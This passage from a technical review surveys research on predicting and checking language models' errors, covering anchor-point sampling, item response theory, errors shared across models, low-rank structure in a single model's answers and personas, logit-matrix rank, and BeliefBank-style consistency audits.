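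Individual answers were harder to predict. The method correctly predicted 80 per cent of a new model's answers, using data from ten earlier models and the new model's results on ten anchor points. Five of the six tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. Using 100 anchor points instead of ten raised the figure only to 81 per cent. A simpler method did almost as well, at 79 per cent. It found the earlier model that agreed most with the new one on ten random questions, then copied that model's other answers.

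The number of checks was therefore not the main obstacle. Vivek and colleagues point to unusual models whose answers don't follow the patterns in earlier models' answers, and have no theory of which earlier models to learn from.

### Why scores are easier to predict than answers

Suppose half of all models get 90 per cent of questions right, the other half get 50 per cent right, and the errors fall at random. One number per model, its accuracy, then describes everything predictable in the table. Ten checks will usually show which kind of model a checker has, and this predicts its score on 1,000 further questions to within about three percentage points. But if the model is the weaker kind, about half of its unchecked answers are wrong, and even another hundred checks wouldn't show which of the rest are wrong.

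Real models can also have similar scores and very different errors. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a benchmark made up mostly of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. If each model's errors had fallen at random, this number would have been about 2,830, so the two models tend to fail on some of the same questions, but far from all of them.

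Many successors to *Anchor Points* use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each question its own difficulty and discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the theory to choose different questions for different models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, do the same with question data from more than 3,000 models. They write the chance of a correct answer as

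c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination and c is the chance that a weak model gets it right anyway. For a four-option question with c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance.

The test updates its estimate of θ after each answer, then picks the next question at random from the five that would be most informative. It stops when the estimate is precise enough. Li and colleagues then use the estimate to predict the model's score on the whole benchmark. With their strictest stopping rule, the average errors were:

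| Benchmark | Questions in the adaptive test | Error in overall score | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

The adaptive test is about as accurate as a random sample 1.4 to 2.4 times as long. Shortening the test this much is useful, but random sampling works for any table, structured or not, so most of the adaptive test's accuracy is not evidence of structure.

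The questions that best measure a model's ability are also the ones whose answers are hardest to predict. If c is 0, a question's information about θ is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. For a given a, this is largest when p is 50 per cent, and nearly three times its value at 90 per cent. Even with a precise estimate of the model's ability, the chance that it answers such a question correctly is still about 50 per cent.

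Luo and colleagues measured the error for individual answers directly. They hid about a tenth of the entries in a table of answers from 100 models and predicted each one from the rest of the table. They scored the predictions by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual result. Perfect predictions score 0, and predicting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Their best method scored 0.105, about the same as being 88 per cent sure of every answer and right 88 per cent of the time. This is a respectable result, but the method used about nine tenths of the table, including most of each model's other answers.

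Much of the success at this level comes from identifying which questions are hard. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) predicts missing entries in a table of models' responses to safety prompts in several languages. Its item response model had an AUROC of 0.94, but averaging the other models' results for the same prompt and language gave 0.89. That average isn't available for claims whose truth nobody knows.

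All these methods also assume that new models will behave like old ones. On ARC, a science benchmark, the error in Li and colleagues' predicted scores rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points when they tested a family of models left out of the question data, and it was also 4.4 points for models released after the rest. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, warns that the advantage over random sampling may shrink when new models are much stronger than the old ones.

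### Questions that share an answer

Luo and colleagues also placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map, so that a model does better on nearby questions than its ability and the questions' difficulty would predict. Questions from the same task often split into groups by correct answer. In a navigation task, for example, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" formed one group and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another.

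The individual results show how this can happen. On a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies, a model called BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". A version of Gemma did the reverse. The records don't include the models' answers, but always answering "Yes" would produce the first result, and always answering "No" would produce the second.

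Errors like these are perfectly correlated between questions, but they don't help a checker, because finding the errors requires finding the right answers, as it does with a model that calls every statement true. Some of the structure in a low-dimensional table of right and wrong answers can therefore come from the answer key, which a checker doesn't have.

Some structure remained after Luo and colleagues allowed for each model's results on each task and correct answer. The map improved the predictions in all ten trials, but the gain was small, with the Brier score falling from 0.112 to 0.105.

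Grouping questions by subject is more usable. Vivek and colleagues made a similar map from 14 models' answers to questions in six MMLU subjects. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a high school physics question were also high school physics questions. College physics questions were often not among them, though the two subjects shared more vocabulary than any other pair. A checker who went by wording would therefore have grouped questions that models don't get right or wrong together.

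### Wrong answers that models share

The evidence that models make the same mistakes is much stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

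More accurate models agreed with each other more often. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts 60 per cent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if each model's accuracy is one standard deviation higher. Models from the same company also agreed more often, but the link between accuracy and agreement held after allowing for this.

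If two models both get 100 questions wrong and agree on 60 per cent of them, a checker that compares their answers will miss those 60 errors. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model grades another's answers. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning of error, as *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* found on MMLU, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

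*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between about 23 per cent, roughly what chance would produce, and 100 per cent.

On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of these questions, the key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer, so an anchor taken from the key would have introduced a mistake. Rechecking the key is worthwhile when nearly every model chooses the same answer and it differs from the key's.

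Faulty answer keys don't explain most shared errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests five small models on 529 questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. The typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 72. Averaging the models' errors on each question, on a logarithmic scale, still left a typical error of a factor of about 26, because the models tended to miss in the same direction. An audit flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key. Removing those questions reduced the factor only from 26 to 22.

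### Choosing models that fail differently

Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared error, because even unrelated models would tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this and examines whether pairs of models that write differently also fail differently.

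They first collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between two texts is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would take 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes in each response and removed the part of the distance predictable from the shuffled versions. The remaining distance reflects the order of the characters, not just which ones appear.

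Next, each model answered the questions in ten benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou took the attempts in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the rate expected from the two models' overall error rates and from how strongly the other models favoured the same wrong answers. The final score is

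(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

so 0 means no more shared error than expected.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors averaged −0.216, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared errors, as the shared error score was 0.14 both for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart.

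By the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Someone who wants one model to check another could therefore choose a better partner with a few open-ended prompts. But even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected, partly because some questions are hard for every model.

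## Answers of one model across prompts, personas and contexts

Comparing many models can't show how one model's beliefs relate to each other, because each model is only one row of the table. To get a full table from one model, researchers vary the wording of the question, the character the model plays, or the text before the question. What a low dimension means depends on which of these they vary.

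| What varies | Rows | Columns | What a low dimension would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Cases, such as patients | Differently worded questions about the same case | One answer about a case predicts the model's other answers about it |
| Personas | Described people | Attitude questions | A persona's answers to a few questions predict its other answers |
| Contexts | Opening passages | Possible continuations | The model's predictions after one passage are a mixture of its predictions after others |

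Anchoring needs the model's mistakes about different things to be related, and these tables differ in how close they come to measuring that.

### One number for each case

Suppose a doctor asks a language model how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, then whether to screen the patient, then whether to bet that the patient has the disease. If the model has a belief about this patient, all three answers should depend on that belief.

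*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases are people from a US health survey who may have chronic kidney disease. The second set are players of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The third set are social science experiments, and the model predicts which of two conditions had the higher average result.

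The model answered 16 questions about each case. It gave a probability in one, chose between five levels of likelihood in two, and made a yes-or-no decision in thirteen. Twelve of the decisions came with a rule for when to say yes, and Smolin and Wilder wrote each rule in three equivalent ways. In the first version of one rule, the model should screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In the second, it should decide on the basis that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The third is a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. At probability p, the bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20 per cent.

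Smolin and Wilder then gave each case i a single number z_i between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. If P is the chance that the model says yes to question j about that case, their formula is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α_j + β_j log(z_i / (1 − z_i))

with β_j above 0, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers α_j and β_j describe the question and are the same for every case. Suppose β_j is 2 and α_j is 2.77. The model then says yes half the time when z_i is 0.2, 75 per cent of the time when it is 0.3, and 16 per cent of the time when it is 0.1.

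They estimated α_j and β_j from some of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z_i from the model's answers to the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the more capable models, the concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

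Giving each case a second number produced no detectable improvement, nor did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

Weaker models also had beliefs of a sort but applied them inconsistently. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction to screen. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, largely lacked this gap.

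This is close to an ideal case because, if the formula holds, the table of log-odds for the yes-or-no questions has rank at most 2. Each row is then a fixed pattern (the α_j) plus a multiple of another fixed pattern (the β_j), so someone who knows both patterns can estimate the rest of a new patient's row from a single informative answer.

### Why one patient doesn't correct another

The completed row contains the model's answers, which may all be wrong. Checking a patient's medical record would show whether the patient has the disease, and so correct all the answers about that patient. But each of the 500 patients has a separate value of z_i, and nothing in the formula connects these values. The formula would fit equally well if the model had picked each value at random. Checking one patient's record therefore leaves the other 499 as uncertain as before.

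The model's beliefs about different patients might still share an error. If the model put every patient's risk ten percentage points too high, a checker could discover this from some of the medical records and lower all the other estimates too. But a shared error would barely affect the fit, because the fit compares the model's answers with each other and not with the records.

Comparing a capable model's different answers about the same patient also tells a checker little about whether the model is wrong. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's decisions contain any information about the true outcome beyond what z_i provides. On their measure, which is zero when the decisions add nothing, capable models averaged below 5 per cent.

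A model's belief can also change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case in five separate runs, and asked for a probability five times after the reasoning in each run. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in reasoning between runs. Answers from one run helped predict answers from another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers from the same run. Finding out what a model believes about a case may therefore require averaging over several runs.

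### Simulated people with fewer independent opinions

Market researchers have started to use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model and ask it to answer as that person would. If the model's answers to different questions are more strongly correlated than real people's answers, a few of a persona's answers will predict many of the others.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared 14,000 European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, with simulated versions of them. Each persona listed the real person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age and health, and their answers to 21 questions about values. The models answered 15 attitude questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion. Suchecki and Florès asked each question separately, so a model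 could not see its earlier answers and make the new one match.

They measured effective dimension by the participation ratio, which can be at most 15 for 15 questions. This ratio can also be turned into a typical correlation. Because they scaled every question to have the same variation, the ratio equals

15 / (1 + 14q)

where q is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The typical correlation below is the square root of q.

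| Who answered | Participation ratio | Typical correlation between two questions | Variation in one answer that another predicts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.67 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.03 | 0.38 | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.31 | 0.36 | 13% |

The simulated people have about half as many independent patterns of opinion as the real people. But one answer still leaves most of the variation in another unexplained, so a dimension of about five does not mean that five answers would determine the other ten.

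The models' answers also depended more on the 31 attributes in the persona's description than real people's answers did. These attributes accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers, 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. Values that resembled the question had a particularly strong effect on the models' answers. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, concern for nature accounted for 62 per cent of what the attributes could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 per cent for real people's.

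Suchecki and Florès suggest that the answers may have low dimension partly because the model uses the same few values for many questions, which would make the answers rise and fall together. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, they left out the three attributes that had mattered most for each question. This removed about half of the variation that the persona had explained.

Asking the model again didn't restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the variation in real people's answers that the attributes didn't explain.

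This low dimension could mislead someone who used it to predict real people's opinions, which are less closely related than Gemini's simulated ones. If a pollster knew a person's answers to three questions and inferred the other twelve from the correlations in Gemini's answers, the inferences would tend to be too confident. A few answers can therefore predict many others in Gemini's table but predict real people's answers poorly.

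### Constraint between political opinions

In political science, "constraint" is the extent to which a person's opinions on different issues go together. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, take the idea from the political scientist Philip Converse. In their summary, Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only weakly constrained, and that strong constraint occurs mainly among people who follow politics.

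Bang and colleagues used language models to simulate respondents to three US surveys, based on each respondent's age, sex, race, education, party and ideology. They used Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B for all three surveys and GPT-6.1-Sol for one. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. When the researchers compared two groups of real people, this ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance differences between samples can't explain the stronger correlations. Party also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated opinions as in real ones.

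GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratios, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have helped it keep the answers consistent. Qwen and Gemma answered one question at a time, but their correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.6 to 3.2 times the human level.

Common remedies include raising the temperature (which makes a model's answers more random), telling the model to avoid stereotypes, and adding a life story to the persona. Bang and colleagues found that these weaken the correlations, but mostly by adding noise. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated people, when asked twice, were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people who were asked again after ten days.

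Noise in a model's answers is a problem for any measure of effective dimension, since it weakens correlations and so raises the participation ratio. A high ratio can mean that the model has many independent opinions or that its answers are unreliable. Researchers need to ask each question more than once to tell the difference.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a stable level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities, and some departures from its party's usual positions, with more departures for personas less interested in politics. Their method came closer to the human correlations than the others at the same level of consistency, in all six combinations of survey and open model, although a gap remained. So the low dimension comes partly from the prompt, and a fuller description of the person can raise it.

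### Why answers in character are weak evidence about errors

Most attitude questions, such as whether a persona is satisfied with life or worried about the climate, have no correct answer. Correlations between attitudes therefore can't show whether factual mistakes occur together.

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because it used statements of fact. In an earlier survey, 564 people in the US rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The subjects included health, history, economics and the supernatural. Nine independent factors accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the correlations between statements. One factor covered twelve statements about ghosts and similar matters, and another covered six politically divisive claims, including one about gun laws.

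People's factual mistakes therefore cluster, at least on these subjects. But the survey's designers chose statements that people disagree about, and beliefs about ghosts or gun laws are probably more closely related than beliefs about birthdays or the boiling points of metals.

Chuang and colleagues then asked four language models to play the survey's respondents. They gave the model a person's demographic details and that person's opinion on one statement, and measured how far its other answers were from the person's own, on a scale from −3 to 3. With only the demographic details, ChatGPT was off by 1.70 points on average. Adding an opinion from the same group of statements reduced this to 1.34, but adding one from a different group left it almost unchanged at 1.67. The other three models also improved with an opinion from the same group, but they got slightly worse with one from a different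 group.

If factual errors behaved the same way, a checker would need at least one anchor in each group. But Chuang and colleagues measured the distance from a person's opinion, not from the truth, so a model playing a believer in ghosts does well on their measure when it says that ghosts exist.

In an example cited from earlier work, ChatGPT gave the exact figure when asked what the US unemployment rate was when President Obama left office. When told to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican, it gave a figure that was too high, much as real partisans do. The model had the right answer available and gave a wrong one to suit the role. Counting the inflated figure as one of the model's false beliefs would mean trying to correct a mistake that the model doesn't make when it answers normally.

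All the personas also come from the same model. The correlations between their answers show which opinions the model predicts a person will hold together, and those predictions could be accurate whether or not the model's own beliefs are correct.

The persona account of truthfulness suggests that a model's default way of answering is itself a kind of character. If so, personas would matter more, and the model's ordinary mistakes might also come in groups, such as those a well-read but outdated textbook author would make. That is a reason to look for such groups, but the persona studies don't test for them.

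### A table of passages and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a much larger table that doesn't depend on questions or characters. Each row is a history, a passage the model has read. Each column pairs a future, a piece of text that might follow, with one possible next token after it.

For example, the history could be "The village has an airfield, and its runway is", the future "about a mile" and the next token "long". The entry records how strongly the model expects "long" after reading the other two pieces joined together. For a history h, a future f and a token z, it is

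log P(z | h, f) − (the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′)

Golowich and colleagues call this the logit matrix. If it has rank d, the rows of some d histories can be combined to give the row of any other history. Everything in a history that affects the model's later predictions would then fit into a list of d numbers.

Most language models compute their next-token scores from a fixed-length list of numbers, so their design already limits the rank when the future is empty. Golowich and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't carry over to longer futures, where the rank could grow exponentially with the length of the text. A low rank for longer futures would therefore be a finding about the trained model.

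They took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from different Wikipedia passages and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. This gives about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns, so the rank can't exceed about 10,000. They then calculated the singular values, or the strengths of the patterns. From the second value onwards, the ith singular value was roughly proportional to

1 / i^α

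with an exponent α that depended on the model.

### Why the threshold is one half

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared entries. Under the power law, the ith pattern's share of this sum is proportional to 1/i^(2α).

When α is exactly ½, the shares are in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit as the table gets larger. The first 500 terms add up to 6.8, the first 10,000 to 9.8 and the first million to 14.4. In a large enough table, the first 500 patterns, or any other fixed number, would make up a negligible share of the total.

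When α is above ½, the sum approaches a finite limit, so a fixed number of patterns can capture any chosen share below 100%, however large the table becomes. When α is below ½, the sum grows faster than it does at ½, and the number of patterns needed for a close approximation grows in proportion to the size of the table.

Golowich and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and found exponents slightly above ½ for most of the trained models they tested. For OLMo-1b before any training, the exponent was about 0.374. The two figures are on opposite sides of the ½ threshold, but they are not a direct before-and-after comparison because OLMo-1b is a smaller model.

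Being above the threshold doesn't make the rank small. If the power law held exactly, the 500 strongest patterns would leave out the following shares of the squared mass:

| Exponent | Table of rank 10,000 | Table of rank 1,000,000 | Infinite table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1b) | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 (the threshold) | 31% | 53% | 100% |
| 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | 24% | 40% | 61% |
| 1 (for comparison) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

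With an exponent of 0.536, about 8,600 patterns would capture half of the squared mass of an infinite table, and about 44 trillion would capture 90 per cent. Both numbers are finite, as the theory requires, but 44 trillion patterns is too many to be of practical use.

The exponent, 0.536, is also only slightly above the threshold of 0.5. Golowich and colleagues report that it tends to fall slightly as they include more histories and futures. They suggest that the first few singular values, which don't quite follow the power law, have less influence on the fit in larger tables. A further fall to below 0.5 would reverse the conclusion about very large tables.

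### Good predictions from a poor approximation

Golowich and colleagues also used a different test, based on the model's next-token probabilities. For each history and future, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities and those from a low-rank version of the table. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The two tests can give different results. Adding 1 to the scores of all 50 tokens after a given history and future adds 50 to the squared error but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An approximation could therefore miss much of the squared mass and still predict text well, so the shares of 24 and 61 per cent are not estimates of how badly a version with 500 patterns would predict the next word.

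On the KL test, the gap shrank steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and it followed a similar curve in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured the average size of the error per entry for OLMo2-1b. The error fell as about 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so halving it takes a rank about a thousand times higher.

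The relations between histories have some practical use. In their first paper, Golowich and colleagues continued 50 Wikipedia passages by combining OLMo-1b's scores after 40,000 other passages. The resulting text was readable and used details from the original passages, even though the model wasn't given them during generation. But to calculate how to combine the scores, they had first given the model each original passage with many different futures.

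The relations also held when the researchers scrambled the tokens in the futures into nonsense. This suggests that the relations depend on the histories and not on the choice of futures.

But histories with similar rows may describe unrelated facts. The history closest to a passage about an airfield in Nigeria was about a former air force base in Canada, part of which is now an airport. The model predicts similar words after both, but a mistake about the Nigerian runway has no bearing on the Canadian one.

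Factual details may even be what a low-rank version of the table loses. The length of one runway, for example, affects the model's predictions for only a few histories and futures, so leaving it out would barely change the average error on any of these tests.

### Measuring whether one model's errors move together

All three kinds of table contain fewer independent patterns than their size would allow. In Smolin and Wilder's work, the patterns connect answers about the same case. In the persona studies they connect opinions within a character, and in Golowich and colleagues' work they connect passages that lead to similar text. None of these studies directly measures whether a model that is wrong about one subject is more likely to be wrong about another.

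Measuring this would require a table of factual errors from one model answering as itself. The columns would be thousands of questions from many subjects, with independently checked answers. Each entry would record whether the model was wrong and, if so, which wrong answer it gave, since a checker needs to know what to change.

The rows are harder to choose, because a model's ordinary answers fill only one, and one row isn't enough to tell which errors occur together. Researchers could add rows by putting different neutral texts before the questions or by sampling new reasoning each time. But the beliefs that most need correcting are the false ones a model holds firmly, and those would be wrong in every row, so they would have no measurable correlation with anything.

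Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would vary more, but their answers would also improve together as training went on. Researchers would have to subtract this general improvement before looking for links between particular errors.

A table with few rows can also look structured by accident. Suppose a model makes unrelated errors on 1,000 questions, and researchers record them in 50 rows. The participation ratio would be only about 47, because 50 rows can't contain more than 50 patterns. Researchers could allow for this by shuffling the entries within each column, which keeps each question's error rate but breaks any links between questions. Only a ratio clearly below the shuffled table's would be evidence of structure.

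The most direct test would be to check a few of the model's answers in one row, then use patterns from the other rows to predict its errors on the rest of that row. Researchers would compare these predictions with a simple baseline that uses only the model's overall accuracy and its error rate on each question. Reporting results separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show whether the method had merely detected a habit of saying yes.

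Researchers could also choose the revealed questions from one subject and use them to predict errors in another. If checks on Roman emperors improved the predictions for other Roman history but not for chemistry, a checker would need checked facts in every subject the model had to answer about.

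## Audits of consistency between related answers

Finding statistical patterns in a model's errors takes many rows of answers, but logic can connect two beliefs within a single row. If a model answers that all birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, it should also answer that blackbirds have wings. A consistency audit is a search for answers that break rules like this one. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, so an audit takes much less work than checking facts.

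### Counting broken rules

An auditor asks the model whether each of many statements is true, then adds rules that connect the statements. Most rules are implications ("if it is a dog, it has a tail") or exclusions ("nothing is both a bird and a fish"). The statements and rules together form a constraint graph. Finally, the auditor counts the rules that the answers break.

Kassner and colleagues, who built BeliefBank, measure the result as

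consistency = 1 − (broken rules / rules that apply)

An implication applies only if the model accepts its condition. A model that denies that a poodle is a dog can't break the rule that dogs have tails, and a model that denies everything can't break any implication. To discourage that outcome, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the other direction, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog, a cat or another animal on the list".

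In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller audit of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They used sets of three statements like the ones about blackbirds and measured how often a model that accepted the first two also accepted the third. Claude Instant 1.2 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, but they found no clear trend across the models.

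### Five answers about a platypus

BeliefBank's solver overturns an answer when the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for leaving rules broken. This can repair one error and entrench another. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether the platypus is a mammal (confidence 0.9), is a bird (0.6), feeds its young milk (0.8), lays eggs (0.5) and gives birth to live young (0.7).

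The two implications that apply here are that mammals feed their young milk and that mammals give birth to live young. Breaking either adds a penalty of 0.8. The two exclusions are that nothing is both a mammal and a bird, and that nothing both lays eggs and gives birth to live young. Kassner and colleagues write each exclusion as two one-way rules with a penalty of 1 each, so breaking an exclusion adds a penalty of 2.

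| Statement | Model | After the solver | After also checking that it lays eggs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a mammal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is a bird | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| It feeds its young milk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It lays eggs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It gives birth to live young | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Answers right** | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
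| **Consistency** | 33% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The repair with the lowest total penalty (1.1) correctly rejects "bird" (0.6) but also rejects "lays eggs" (0.5), a true belief that contradicted the false one about live young. The false belief remains because a rule supports it. The number of correct answers hasn't changed, but an auditor would no longer find any broken rules.

If someone then checks that the platypus lays eggs and fixes that answer, the repair with the lowest total penalty, 1.6, classifies the platypus as a bird. The correct set of answers has a penalty of 2.1, because the platypus is an exception to the rule about live young. The solver reaches the correct set if someone also checks that the platypus is a mammal, or that it isn't a bird. In this example, a single true anchor makes two other answers worse, and the correct answers are less consistent than two of the wrong sets.

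Kassner and colleagues report cases where a solver, used to make a model's beliefs consistent, corrected a wrong answer and cases where it overturned a right one. The model had classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". But the model had also correctly marked "a rat is a cat" as false, and the solver changed this to true because several weak clues, such as having a tail and catching mice, together outweighed the original answer.

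### What BeliefBank gained

Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021. They scored accuracy by F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements to which it answers "yes". They also tried feedback, which means adding three of the model's earlier answers about the same animal or plant before a new question.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
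|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |

Using both methods together gave an F1 of 86.6. These are large gains, but two features of the experiment favoured the solver. First, Macaw accepted too many false statements, an error that exclusions are well suited to correcting. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only about 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Second, the answer key came largely from the same rules that the solver enforced, so an exception to a rule could make the key and the solver's output wrong in the same way.

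Feedback about other animals and plants had no significant effect, as one would expect if facts about one species are weak evidence about another. Feedback could also spread mistakes. When Kassner and colleagues showed Macaw its earlier answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

In a brief trial, a person corrected every wrong belief in the first tenth of the answers, six on average, and the solver ran as usual on the rest. F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the gain from the corrected answers. This is some evidence that checked answers help correct the rest, but someone has to check the whole tenth to find its errors.

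### When a model knows a fact but not its neighbours

A model can also give the right answer without knowing much about the subject. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, call a belief structured if the model answers related questions correctly and consistently, and unstructured if the model has memorised an isolated fact.

They built a set of 2,000 questions with about eight neighbouring facts each. These facts might be prerequisites of the answer, consequences of it, or other facts about the same subject. If p is how often the model answers the main question correctly in repeated trials, and p₁ to p_m are the corresponding rates for the m neighbours, the score is

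p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100, 100, 80 and 50 per cent of the time scores about 0.80. If it gets even one neighbour wrong every time, it scores 0.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether structured beliefs survive misleading context. In one test, the model answered after reading remarks from other speakers, who either gave a wrong answer or made true statements about the wrong person or thing. For example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but changed its answer when the other speakers favoured Jacob Palis.

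The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly in all 30 trials without interference. It compares the 35 per cent with the lowest scores to the 35 per cent with the highest.

| Model | Accuracy lost, lowest scores | Accuracy lost, highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

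Giving the same answer 30 times is therefore weak evidence that a model firmly believes it, and knowing related facts is better evidence. But the related facts may not be what makes the belief firm, because a model that has read a lot about a subject would probably know both the fact and the related ones well.

Computing the score also requires an answer key, because it counts correct neighbours. A model with a detailed but entirely false account of a subject would score 0 even if the account never contradicted itself.

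### A hundred million claims from one model

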